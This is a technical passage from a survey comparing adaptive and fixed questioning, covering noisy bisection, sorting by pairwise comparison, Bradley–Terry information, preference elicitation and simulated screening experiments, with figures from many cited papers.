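Jedynak and colleagues tested the fixed questions on finding a letter T in noisy images of 65,536 pixels. Sixteen questions asked for the digits of the letter's row and column, and the program then checked pixels one at a time, starting with the most likely. The theory predicted 12.32 bits of remaining entropy after the sixteen questions, and the measured average was 12.3. The program needed about 2,020 checks on average, a fifteenth as many as an exhaustive search.

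The equality also holds for groups of respondents. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero, 2013) considers several respondents with different error rates who all know something about the same target. Questioning them one after another, with each question based on the previous replies, reduces expected entropy no more than asking them all well-chosen questions at once. In both cases the reduction is the sum of the respondents' capacities.

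The proof needs a continuous scale, because a questioner can always cut a continuous distribution exactly in half. With only a few separate positions, noisy answers can create a small gap. For example, with four equally likely positions, three questions and a 10% chance that each answer is wrong, the best fixed questionnaire asks for both binary digits of the position and whether they are equal, and gains 1.39 bits. An adaptive questioner gains 1.41 bits by using the third question to ask whether the position is the one indicated by the first two answers.

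The equality also fails when there are several targets. *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014) considers questions of the form "How many of the targets are in this set?", which an interviewer could use to find the several issues a respondent cares about. In this setting, a fixed dyadic policy comes within a factor of two of the best adaptive one, but a greedy adaptive policy reduces expected entropy more than the dyadic policy does, even without noise.

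### Equal entropy and unequal error

Entropy gives every digit the same weight, but a wrong first digit moves the estimate by half the scale and a wrong tenth digit by only about a thousandth. Under the dyadic policy, the questioner asks for each digit once and cannot correct a mistake. With 10% wrong answers, the expected squared error never falls below 0.03 on a scale of length 1, however many digits the questioner asks for. This is a typical error of 17% of the scale, compared with 29% before any question. Under bisection, the error shrinks towards zero because later questions expose early mistakes.

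A fixed questionnaire can repeat the questions about the important digits. Variani and colleagues simulated all 66 ways of dividing ten questions among three digits, with noise that misreported 10% of zeros and 20% of ones. The best was to ask for the first digit six times, the second three times and the third once. Each further digit requires more repeats of all the earlier ones, so the number of questions needed for k reliable digits is proportional to k². The squared error after n questions therefore falls only like e^(−c√n), while with bisection it falls like e^(−cn), with a different c. Variani and colleagues conjectured that no fixed questionnaire could do better than their repetition scheme.

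*Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (Chung, Sadler and colleagues, 2016) describes fixed questionnaires that do better. One divides the scale into many narrow intervals and gives each interval a random string of n yes/no symbols, one for each question. Question i asks whether the target is in an interval whose string has a yes in place i. Any two strings differ in about half of their places, so a few wrong answers rarely make one interval look like another. The squared error falls like e^(−cn). In a simulation, a variant that gives the leading digits extra protection had about a third of the error after some 200 questions.

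A fixed questionnaire therefore needs at most a constant factor more questions than bisection to reach a very small squared error. With the same number of questions, though, their errors can still differ greatly. In simulations by Chung and colleagues with 30% wrong answers and fewer than 200 questions, a close relative of bisection had a squared error 10 to 1,000 times smaller than that of either fixed questionnaire.

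The results are similar if the questioner has to get within a distance δ, called the resolution, of the target with a small chance of failure. *Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise* (Kaspi, Shayevitz and Javidi, 2016) explains that, if the noise is the same for every question, adaptive and fixed questioning both need about log₂(1/δ)/C questions as δ goes to zero, where C is the capacity of the noisy channel that carries the answers. This is because feedback does not raise the capacity of a channel whose errors are independent, a classic result of information theory.

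However, the limit is far off. The table assumes that respondents answer wrongly 10% of the time and that the questioner accepts a 1% chance of failure. The adaptive figures follow from a formula that Kaspi and colleagues give, and the fixed figures from one in Zhou and Hero's *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2019). Both formulas leave out smaller terms, which matter most in the first row.

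| Resolution (share of the scale) | Fixed questions | Adaptive questions, on average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 47 | 21 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 254 | 190 | 1.3 |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 2,066 | 1,879 | 1.1 |

A fixed questionnaire needs extra questions as a margin against wrong answers, but their number grows only with the square root of its length, so the ratio falls as the resolution gets finer. Part of the saving comes from the option to stop, which the fixed figures do not include. No survey needs a resolution of 10⁻³⁰, so only the first row is relevant in practice.

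### Errors that depend on the question

All of these results assume that every question is equally hard to answer. Kaspi and colleagues studied searches in which a question about a larger region gets a noisier answer. For example, a satellite image of a wider stretch of ocean contains more waves and debris that look like a lifeboat. In such searches, a fixed questionnaire needs more questions than an adaptive one even at fine resolutions, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

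Suppose, for instance, that the error rate is 1% plus 0.4 times the share of the scale that the question covers. Every question in a fixed questionnaire has to cover a substantial share of the scale, because the answer to a narrow question is almost always no. The best share, about a quarter, gives 0.39 bits per question. An adaptive questioner soon narrows the search to a small region and then asks only about parts of it, at close to 0.92 bits per question. At fine resolutions, the fixed questionnaire needs about 2.4 times as many questions.

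Kaspi and colleagues also show that the adaptive policy can achieve the best possible performance with just three phases, using fixed questions inside each phase.

*Improved Target Acquisition Rates with Feedback Codes* (2017) considers a search over n possible locations, with normally distributed noise that grows with the size of the region searched. The number of questions saved by adapting grows in proportion to log n when n grows because the same range is divided more finely, and in proportion to n log n when n grows because the range gets longer.

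Zhou and Hero mention people's personal biases as another source of noise that depends on the question. In a survey, the wording of digit questions is more likely to cause trouble. To find someone's ideal tax rate between 0% and 64%, the fourth digit question would be "Is your ideal rate between 4 and 8%, 12 and 16%, 20 and 24%, 28 and 32%, 36 and 40%, 44 and 48%, 52 and 56%, or 60 and 64%?" A respondent has to hold eight bands in mind, and almost every rate is within 2 points of the edge of a band.

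Adaptive halving also leads to difficult questions. The fourth is a simple threshold question, but it is hard to answer because the threshold is within 4 points of the respondent's ideal rate. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues model a person whose answers become less accurate as the questions close in on the target. In their model, this eventually reduces the benefit of having a person assist a machine.

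To illustrate how much the wording could matter, suppose that people answer any threshold question wrongly 5% of the time, and questions with two, four and eight bands wrongly 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. These rates are invented. Four adaptive threshold questions then gain 2.85 bits, the four digit questions gain 1.64 bits, and four fixed thresholds that divide the scale into equal fifths gain 1.79 bits.

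Many survey formats rule out digit questions. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) studies questions in which a person picks a favorite from a few options. This format can separate people only by how they rank the options on offer, and it can merge several follow-ups into one question only if some set of options divides people in the right way.

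## Theorems for rankings and utilities learned from choices

When every question has the form "Which do you prefer, A or B?", how much adapting helps depends on what the questioner wants to learn. With 20 options and consistent answers, a fixed questionnaire needs three times as many questions as an adaptive one to find the full ranking, and ten times as many to find the favorite. If the aim is to estimate how strongly someone prefers one option to another, a fixed questionnaire can do nearly as well as an adaptive one, as long as no preference is very strong.

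### Exact rankings

Suppose a respondent has a definite ranking of 20 films and always answers according to it. Two films that are neighbors in the ranking give the same result against every other film, because both lose to the films above them and beat the films below them. Only comparing the two directly shows which ranks higher. Since any two films might be neighbors, a fixed questionnaire that must work for every respondent needs all 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs.

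If all rankings are equally likely, a questionnaire that leaves out a single pair fails to determine the full ranking for one respondent in ten, because the two films are neighbors that often. Asking a random half of the pairs determines the full ranking for fewer than one respondent in a million. Asking the 190 pairs in random order and stopping once the ranking is certain saves few questions, because the last pair of neighbors comes up after 181 questions on average.

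An adaptive questioner can build the ranking one film at a time, comparing each new film with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 69 questions. There are 20! possible rankings, and no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. Since log₂ 20! is about 61.1, no method can guarantee fewer than 62 questions. Merge insertion, a refinement of the insertion method above, never needs more than 62. The ratio is therefore 190/62, or about 3.1. With 1,000 films it is almost 59.

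The films that an incomplete list leaves unsorted are mostly close together in the ranking. Suppose the list includes each pair with probability 1/2, and take two films with ten others between them. The list determines their order if it compares them directly or compares both with any one film in between. The chance that it does neither is ½ × (3/4)¹⁰, or about 3%. Half the questions are therefore enough for a rough ranking, but almost never for an exact one.

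### Sorting in a few batches

Two batches already save many questions. In the first batch, the questioner picks three films at random as pivots and compares them with each other and with all the rest, which takes 54 questions. The answers divide the other 17 films into four groups, and films in different groups need no further comparison. The second batch compares all pairs within each group, which takes another 54 questions on average, so the total is about 108.

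To sort n items in r rounds, the questioner can compare each item with about n^(1/r) pivots from its own group in every round. This takes about n^(1+1/r) questions per round and shrinks the groups by a factor of about n^(1/r). *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators* (2024) traces the problem to Häggkvist and Hell and cites a proof by Alon and Azar that no r-round method can use fewer than order r · n^(1+1/r) questions on average. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, list the methods that come close to this limit. Alon, Azar and Vishkin reached n^(1+1/r) with random choices, while methods without randomness need at least an extra factor of (log n)^(1/r).

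### Finding the favorite

If the questioner wants only the respondent's favorite film, an adaptive questioner needs 19 questions, because each answer eliminates one film. A fixed questionnaire still needs all 190, since any omitted pair might be the top two. Even a 90% chance of success requires at least 90% of the pairs. For n films, the fixed questionnaire is n/2 times as long as the adaptive one, so adapting saves a larger share of the questions when the aim is the favorite than when it is the full ranking.

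With two batches, the questioner can split the 20 films into six groups of three or four, compare all pairs within each group, and then compare all pairs among the six winners. That takes 24 + 15 = 39 questions. The table gives the counts for consistent answers.

| Aim | One batch | Two batches | Fully adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, 20 films | 190 | about 108 on average | 62 |
| Favorite, 20 films | 190 | 39 | 19 |
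| Full ranking, 1,000 films | 499,500 | about 58,900 on average | at least 8,530 |
| Favorite, 1,000 films | 499,500 | about 8,900 | 999 |

*Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (Braverman, Mao and Peres, 2019) studies the case where each answer is wrong with probability 1/3. The number of questions needed for the full ranking grows by a factor of order log n, to n² log n with one round and n^(3/2) log n with two. Finding the favorite still takes on the order of n² questions with one round and n^(4/3) with two, as it does without errors. The one-round method for the favorite asks about every pair. It splits the list into halves, then quarters, and so on, finds the favorite in each group, and repeats comparisons most often within the smallest groups. Those groups contain few pairs, so the repeats add little to the total.

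### Items with known features

These counts assume that any ranking is possible. Far fewer questions are enough if the respondent's ranking depends only on a few features of the items. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) places the n items at known points in d-dimensional space. The respondent is an unknown point in the same space and prefers nearer items.

Suppose 20 policies lie on a line from left to right. A respondent's choice between two of them shows which side of their midpoint the respondent is on. If all 190 midpoints are different, they cut the line into 191 segments, each corresponding to one ranking. This is the rent problem with 191 levels, so an adaptive questioner needs at most 8 questions, while a fixed questionnaire needs all 190. If the policies are evenly spaced, many midpoints coincide and 37 fixed questions are enough.

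In two dimensions the midpoints become lines that cut the plane into cells. With 20 items there are 17,006 cells, so any adaptive method needs at least 15 questions for some respondents. A fixed questionnaire still needs every pair, because each line separates two cells that differ only in that answer. In d dimensions the number of cells grows like n²ᵈ, so even the best adaptive method needs about 2d log₂ n questions.

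Jamieson and Nowak prove that an adaptive questioner can get within a constant factor of this on average. Their method takes the items in random order and compares each new item with the earlier ones, skipping any question whose answer already follows from the geometry and the earlier answers. After k items, there are about k²ᵈ cells, and the line for a new comparison crosses only about k²ᵈ⁻² of them, so the chance that it crosses the respondent's own cell is proportional to d/k². The new item has k possible comparisons, so it requires about d/k questions on average, and summing this over all items gives a total proportional to d log n.

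Choosing pairs at random is much worse. If the questioner draws m of the N possible pairs, the chance that the answers determine the ranking in d dimensions is at most (m choose d)/(N choose d). For 20 items and half of the pairs, this bound is 25% in two dimensions and 3% in five.

The advantage of adaptive questioning shrinks if an approximate ranking is enough. Jamieson and Nowak show that if the questioner knows the correct order of m randomly chosen items, any ranking that fits both this order and the geometry misorders, on average, a share of pairs at most proportional to d/m². A fixed questionnaire can learn this order by comparing all pairs among the m items, which takes m(m − 1)/2 questions however many items there are in total.

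The adaptive guarantee holds on average over rankings. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of items contain a cell with n − 1 sides, and a respondent in that cell must answer at least n − 1 questions. In simulations with 100 randomly placed items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the method never used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

Real answers may also contradict the geometry. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of the method that settles each doubtful comparison by a vote among related comparisons. They used human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were. With a two-dimensional map of the signals, the method used 14.5% of the pairs and got 31% of the pairwise orderings wrong. The map itself, which they had fitted to all the data, got 23% wrong.

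### How much an uncertain choice reveals

People are less consistent when two options are close, and the standard model of this is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) sets out, each option has a utility u, and the respondent chooses A over B with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = u_A − u_B.

Let y be 1 if the respondent chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the answer is yΔ − ln(1 + e^Δ), which has slope y − p and curvature −p(1 − p) in Δ. The Fisher information, which measures how much one choice reveals about Δ, is the average size of this curvature, p(1 − p). After m such choices, the standard error of the estimate of Δ is about 1/√(m · p(1 − p)).

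| Utility difference Δ | Chance of choosing the better option | Information per choice | Choices for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 602 |

With normally distributed ratings, the information in a question did not depend on the respondent's weights, so a fixed questionnaire could do as well as an adaptive one. With choices, the information does depend on the weights. A question about two equally good options gives more information than five questions about a pair whose utilities differ by 3, but the questioner doesn't know beforehand which pairs are close.

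A question with a fairly predictable answer can, however, be more informative than a near-tie. Suppose two flats differ in size by z, and the questioner wants to know the weight θ that the respondent gives to size. If p is the probability that the respondent picks the larger flat, the information about θ is z² · p(1 − p), because a larger difference in size magnifies the effect of θ. The information is greatest when zθ is 2.4, where the respondent picks the larger flat 92% of the time, so the best question still depends on the unknown θ.

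### Averaging over the prior

A fixed questionnaire must work for every respondent the prior allows. Consider a choice between flat A at some extra rent and flat B. Let u be the respondent's preference for A when the rents are equal, and c the loss of utility from the extra rent. The utility difference between A and B is then u − c, and the answer is most informative when c equals u. An adaptive questioner moves the rent towards the point where the respondent is undecided, and from then on gets close to the maximum information of 0.25 per question. A fixed questionnaire can spread its rents evenly over the possible range of u, but each respondent then answers many questions whose answers are nearly certain given u.

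| Possible range of u | Information per fixed question | Fixed questions for each ideal one |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.23 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 to 0.15 | 1.7 to 3.0 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.025 to 0.05 | 5 to 10 |

The ratios are larger for respondents at the ends of the range than for those in the middle. A designer can improve on even spacing by searching for the list with the highest average score over the prior, where the score is usually the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix. But everyone still gets the same questions, and the wider the prior, the more of them give little information about any one respondent.

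A simple calculation limits how many extra questions a fixed list can need for estimating utilities. Suppose that no utility difference in the available questions exceeds B, and let κ be the information p(1 − p) at a difference of exactly B. Every choice then carries information between κ and 1/4. A designer can ignore this variation and use the pairs that would be best for numerical ratings. Those pairs do not depend on the answers, so they can be fixed in advance. When there are many questions and the aim is to keep the largest error in any utility difference small, this list needs at most 1/(4κ) times as many questions as a list made for someone whose utilities the designer already knows. The factor is 1.27 for B = 1, 2.4 for B = 2, 5.5 for B = 3 and 38 for B = 5.

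Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, prove a related result for finite numbers of questions. They describe each option by d features and assume that the feature vectors and the respondent's weights have length at most 1, so utility differences cannot exceed 2. Their algorithm calculates the best mix of pairs before anyone answers, collects T choices and estimates the weights once. When the estimate is used to pick the best option from each of several sets, the largest utility loss is at most of order d/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm asking about T pairs can lose this much in the worst case, so adapting the questions cannot improve the rate.

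The choice of pairs in a fixed list also matters. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in an estimated utility difference partly by the effective resistance between the two items, which is the resistance between them in an electrical network where every comparison is a wire. Items connected by many short paths of comparisons have a low resistance and therefore a small error.

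For example, take 20 items of equal utility and 190 questions. If the questionnaire arranges the items in a chain and asks ten times about each pair of neighbors, the standard error of the estimated utility difference between the two end items is 2.8. Asking once about every pair of items lowers it to 0.63.

### When preferences may be extremely strong

Without a limit on utility differences, a fixed questionnaire can need more questions than an adaptive one by a factor that grows with the number of items. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) studies the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices from larger sets. Each item has a positive weight e^u, where u is its utility, and the respondent chooses an item from a set with probability proportional to its weight. The aim is to predict the choice probabilities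 for every possible set to within an error ε.

About n log n/ε² adaptive questions are provably enough, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. A single batch needs at least the order of n² log n/ε² questions, so for a fixed ε the gap is at least of order n. The proof of this lower bound also covers randomized questionnaires and questions that offer respondents more than two options. For a fixed ε, a one-batch method comes within a factor of log n of the bound.

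The lower bounds rely on items that come in pairs, where both items in a pair have far larger weights than all items in the pairs below. Comparisons between items from different pairs have predictable results, so with 20 items, only ten of the 190 possible comparisons give information about the weights within the pairs. An adaptive questioner can find these ten by roughly sorting the items. A questioner who must fix the list without knowing the pairs has to spread the questions over all 190 comparisons and so needs 19 times as many for the same precision.

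The adaptive algorithm begins with the same kind of rough sorting. It then groups items of similar weight, compares each item with the center of its group, and links the centers to one another. If one center is so much heavier than another that the lighter one would hardly ever win, the algorithm treats the ratio of their weights as infinite and stops asking about that pair. The one-batch method asks about every pair equally often and then runs an adaptive algorithm on the stored answers.

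Chierichetti and colleagues point out that the problem would be much simpler if the ratio between weights were limited. A questioner could then use a fixed list of n − 1 pairs, comparing a single anchor item with each of the others enough times. The number of questions needed grows with the ratio allowed, because a comparison gives little information when the anchor nearly always wins or loses.

### Rankings and favorites from uncertain choices

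To rank options, the questioner needs only the sign of each utility difference, not its size. A fixed questionnaire does badly at this when a few pairs are much closer than the rest, even if all the differences are small. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a utility difference of ε and the others have a difference of 1. Settling the close pair takes a number of questions proportional to 1/ε², while each of the others takes only a few. A method that aims for equally precise estimates of all the differences needs about d/ε² questions, and so does a fixed list written without knowing which pair is close. An adaptive questioner needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions against 200, before constants and logarithmic factors.

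Their adaptive rule keeps a confidence interval for each utility difference and asks about the pair whose interval must shrink most to exclude zero. Once a pair's interval excludes zero, the rule asks no more questions about that pair, even if the interval is wide.

Another version of the algorithm works in batches. It asks a fixed mix of questions in each batch, then drops the pairs whose estimated difference is clearly large enough. The threshold halves with every batch, so about six batches are enough if the smallest difference is 0.1. At the end, the algorithm asks all its questions again as a fixed list, because the confidence bounds in the proof require questions that do not depend on the answers. Adapting therefore takes up to twice as many questions in this version.

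A questioner who knew the weights could use an ideal mix of questions without adapting. Zhao and Jun compare the main term in their batch algorithm's guarantee with a lower bound that applies to every method, fixed or adaptive. They prove that if utility differences are at most B, the two are within a factor of 1/(8κ), ignoring constants and logarithms. This factor is about 2.8 for B = 3 and 19 for B = 5. The guarantee is thus tightest when utility differences are small, which also favors a fixed questionnaire for estimating utilities. Even then, a fixed questionnaire can be far behind on the ranking if there are a few near-ties.

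*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives an exact result for finding the best k of n items. Any wrong answer ranks some item from the true top k below an item outside it, and there are k(n − k) such pairs. If the utilities are known, the ideal mix of questions makes the most easily confused of these pairs as easy as possible to tell apart. This mix also determines a lower limit on the average number of questions, even for adaptive methods.

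The algorithm estimates the utilities after each answer, adjusts its target mix slightly, and asks about the pair that has fallen furthest behind its target share. It stops when the answers rule out every possible swap. As the permitted chance of error goes to zero, the average number of questions matches the lower bound, including constants. In this limit, a questioner needs the answers only to learn the right mix and to decide when to stop.

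How much this helps depends on the utilities. Suppose that the best of 20 items is 0.5 above the runner-up and the other 18 are 3 below the runner-up. A fixed questionnaire that asks once about each of the 190 pairs compares the top two directly only once. Their comparisons with the other 18 items add indirect evidence, but all 190 questions together give only as much information about the difference between the top two as 2.3 direct questions would. The standard error of the estimated difference is 1.35, much larger than the true difference of 0.5, so the favorite remains in doubt.

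An adaptive questioner can rule out the other 18 with about five questions each and use the remaining 100 on the top two, which lowers the standard error to 0.21. The fixed questionnaire would need about 8,100 questions to match that, 43 times as many.

Adaptive questioning helps little if the other 19 items are equally good and only slightly worse than the best. The ideal mix then devotes 38% of the questions to pairs that include the best item. Asking about all pairs equally often devotes 10% to those pairs and needs only 1.4 times as many questions.

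## Simulated respondents

In computer simulations, adaptive questioning beats a well-designed fixed questionnaire when there are few questions relative to the number of things to learn, and the advantage shrinks as questions are added. However, many simulations compare an adaptive policy only with random questions or other adaptive policies, so they provide little evidence about the adaptivity gap.

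A simulation estimates the instance gap for one problem, even if that problem is too complicated for an exact calculation, whereas the theorems bound the gap over a class of problems. The researcher draws a hidden state, such as a set of utilities, from a prior, and a program generates answers from a statistical model. The researcher uses each policy to ask the simulated respondent the same number of questions, then compares the resulting conclusions with the hidden state. Repeating this for hundreds or thousands of respondents gives an average score for each policy.

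A simulation can test only known policies, so the ratio understates the gap if a better adaptive policy exists and overstates it if a better fixed questionnaire exists.

### Why random questions are a poor baseline

In the flat-rating example, the best pair of ratings gives 2.38 bits whether or not the questioner adapts. Ratings of two different flats picked at random from the six combinations of location and style give 1.99 bits on average. A simulation that compared an adaptive policy with random questions would therefore show a 20% advantage for the adaptive policy, although the instance gap is exactly 1.

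Comparing adaptive questioning with random questions combines the benefit of choosing good questions with the benefit of choosing them based on earlier answers. To separate the two, the researcher has to compare adaptive questioning with a fixed questionnaire optimised for the same prior, answer model and score.

### Screening many factors with few runs

Lejeune Herman and colleagues include such a baseline. They simulate screening experiments, in which a laboratory wants to know which of many factors affect a process, for example which ingredients and conditions raise a mould's output of an enzyme. In each run, the experimenter sets every factor high or low and measures the result, which is a weighted sum of the settings, plus joint effects for some pairs of factors and a random error. Most factors have almost no effect. The same model could describe someone who rates flats with many attributes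 but cares about only a few of them.

Their adaptive policy is a neural network that uses the results so far to pick the settings for the next run. They train it beforehand on simulated experiments. The fixed design is a list of runs that they optimise for the same model and the same objective.

They split the information that the runs provide into two parts:

total information = information about which factors matter + information about how much they matter, given which ones do.

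The "how much" part also covers the size of the random errors. Once the experimenter knows which factors matter, the model is the same as for the flat ratings, so the log-determinant formula applies and the information gained does not depend on the results. Lejeune Herman and colleagues conclude that the whole benefit of adapting comes from learning which factors matter.

This conclusion is slightly too strong when there are few runs. The formula depends on the settings, and the best settings for measuring one group of factors may be poor for another. A fixed design has to serve every possible group, but an adaptive policy that has found the right group can choose later runs to suit it. With enough runs and no joint effects, an experimenter can vary all the factors independently, and this design is best for every group.

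The paper predicts that the advantage of adapting disappears once there are as many runs as effects to check. That means 15 runs for 15 factors if joint effects are ignored, and 36 runs for 8 factors and their 28 pairs. The paper presents this as a rough guide, since fewer runs may be enough if few factors matter.

They measure accuracy by F1, which rewards a policy for naming the factors that matter and penalises it for naming others:

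F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly named + missed).

A perfect answer scores 1. If three factors matter and a policy names two of them and one other, it scores 4/6, or 0.67.

| Target | Factors | Runs | Adaptive network | Optimised fixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that matter | 15 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Factors that matter | 15 | 16 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Factors that matter | 26 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
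| Pairs with a joint effect | 6 | 14 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Pairs with a joint effect | 6 | 24 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

When about three of 15 factors matter, the adaptive and fixed designs are statistically indistinguishable with 10 or more runs, somewhat fewer than predicted. With 16 runs, they score about the same for up to 16 factors, and the adaptive network does better with 18 or more. With 26 factors, 30% of the factors the adaptive network names are wrong, compared with 38% for the fixed design.

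The largest ratio, about 5 at four runs, is hard to interpret. The program names a factor only if its probability of mattering is above one half, so a design that leaves every factor at or below one half scores 0 even if it has provided some information. Three of the five fixed designs produced for this case scored below 0.05. A simpler adaptive rule, which drops the least promising factors in stages, beat the network at four runs with a score of 0.29, though it levelled off at about 0.50 from 12 runs. A greedy policy based on information gain scored 0.05, hardly more than the fixed design.

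Adapting does not always help when there are fewer runs than effects. With 8 factors and at most 24 runs, well below the 36 effects, there was no clear difference between the adaptive and fixed designs in identifying joint effects, and both scored about 0.7 at 24 runs. With 6 factors, adapting helped mainly between 12 and 16 runs, when the network had enough runs to find the important factors and still had some left to test pairs of them. The paper suggests that the numbers of runs tried for 8 factors missed the corresponding range.

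### Simulations of one person's preferences

Among recent preference simulations, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Its questioner tries to find a person's best option by asking how many times better one option is than another. The logarithm of each answer is the true difference in log-weight plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. As with the flat ratings, the values of the answers do not affect how precisely the questioner knows the weights as a whole. Adapting can still help, because only the best option matters and comparisons between two poor options are of little use.

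Their adaptive method, ALEC, ranks the options after every answer. It compares the current leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet met, and moves on to the runner-up when the leader has met them all. Every method in the simulation starts from the same random set of comparisons, with as many comparisons as there are options. Three of the other methods are useful as baselines:

- Random questions.
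- A rule that picks pairs to make the estimates of all the weights as precise as possible. It looks only at which pairs the questioner has already compared, never at the answers, so it produces a fixed questionnaire.
- A "frozen" version of ALEC, which ranks the options once after the starting comparisons and keeps to that order. It revises its plan once, so it is a policy with two rounds and not a fixed questionnaire.

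The table shows how often each method identifies the best of 15 options with 30 questions, over 1,000 simulated respondents per row.

| Error σ | Random | Fixed | One revision | ALEC | All 105 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 74.2% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 82.1% | 85.5% |
| 0.30 | 61.4% | 60.6% | 66.5% | 68.2% | 76.1% |
| 0.50 | 43.8% | 47.9% | 49.9% | 56.0% | 67.5% |

Averaged over the three rows, ALEC is 9 percentage points ahead of random questions. The better fixed questionnaire accounts for about 2 of those points, a single revision adds 3.4, and re-ranking after every later answer adds another 3.3. The ratio of ALEC to the fixed questionnaire is 1.11. The true instance gap may differ slightly, because the fixed rule is designed to estimate the weights of all the options precisely instead of finding the best option.

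With only 7 options, ALEC does no better than its frozen version. Its advantage also disappears when the simulated respondents more often have one clear favorite, because a rough ranking then already puts the right option first. With 15 options and 45 questions, ALEC identifies the best option about as often as asking about all 105 pairs does when the errors are small or moderate, and 2.3 points less often when they are large.

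Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) study attitudes to risk in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*. Their questions offer a choice between a certain amount and a lottery that pays the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the answer shows whether the utility of the certain amount is above or below p. The method keeps every utility curve that fits the answers. The next question offers the amount at which the highest and lowest remaining curves are furthest apart, with p set halfway between them.

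They test it on a simulated investor who receives a question every four weeks. An automated adviser uses the answers and real returns from 2020 to 2023 to pick a portfolio. They then measure the mean squared difference between its weekly returns and those of the portfolio that is best under the investor's true utility. With the new method, the difference is 0.000091 after 11 answers and 0.000035 after 44. With the best rival method, it is still 0.000110 after 44 answers.

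All the rival methods are adaptive too, so these figures don't measure the adaptivity gap. The gap may well be large, because questions about one amount work like the rent questions. The comparison also depends on how well the authors tune the rival methods. One of these methods ended with a squared difference of 0.000336 or 0.000110 depending only on its starting points. The test uses a single true utility curve, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on average across people.

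Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, test whether it helps to plan several questions ahead. Their method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of future questions and answers and favors the questions that lead to the largest total reduction in uncertainty. Simulated respondents answered up to 8 questions, each a choice between two options from a set of 6 to 10 described by 2 to 5 criteria. The method left less uncertainty than five other adaptive rules and random questions, and in most settings its lead grew with the number of questions.

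Again there is no fixed baseline, and the score is how much uncertainty remains under the program's own model. A policy could score well even if its model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek instead check whether the option the program picks is truly the best.

### One person or a population

Adapting is much less useful for learning a population's average than for learning one person's preferences. In the rent example with 16 levels, a researcher can estimate the average limit by asking each person one question about a randomly chosen level from 1 to 15. If the share of yes answers is s, the estimated average is 1 + 15s.

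Suppose the researcher can ask 3,600 questions in all. Asking 900 people four adaptive questions each reveals each person's limit exactly, but the average still has a standard error of 0.15 levels because another 900 people would have different limits. Asking 3,600 people one random question each needs no adapting and gives a smaller standard error of 0.125 levels, but the researcher has to recruit four times as many people and learns very little about any of them.

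Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, simulate an adaptive survey to estimate the share of a population that would choose each of seven products. Each question shows some of the products and asks for a favorite. The simulated respondents choose according to the multinomial logit model, with the shares as weights, and leave a question unanswered with a probability that depends on the number of products shown.

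| Question choice | Squared error after 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Largest expected information gain | 0.0152 |
| Random | 0.0130 |
| Information gain × chance of an answer, full search | 0.0119 |
| Information gain × chance of an answer, quick search | 0.0117 |

Adaptively choosing questions to maximise expected information gain does worse than choosing them at random, because it does not account for the risk that people will not answer. Multiplying the gain by the estimated chance of an answer makes the error about 10% smaller than with random questions.

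The only non-adaptive baseline is random questions, which leaves out the obvious fixed questionnaire of asking everyone to choose from all seven products. If all 100 respondents answered, the expected squared error of the raw shares would be at most (1 − 1/7)/100, or 0.0086. The fixed question would match the best adaptive figure if about three quarters of them answered. Fukuda and Inoue also prove that no choice of questions, adaptive or not, can make the expected squared error fall faster than one over the number of questions. The error of the raw shares already falls at that rate, so adapting can reduce it only by a constant factor.

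The fixed question also needs fewer assumptions. Suppose that 40% of people prefer product A, 40% prefer B and 20% prefer C. According to the simulation's model, B would get two thirds of the choices if A were not offered. But if everyone who prefers A has C as a second choice, B would get only 40%. Researchers need the model to combine the answers from a survey that shows people subsets of the products, but they can count the choices directly if the survey shows all the products.

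### When the model is wrong

Researchers generate simulated respondents' answers from a model, so the answers fit that model. Simulated respondents do not get tired, misread questions or change their minds unless they are programmed to. A simulation therefore shows how much adaptive questioning would help if the model were right, but only experiments with people can show how often the model is right.

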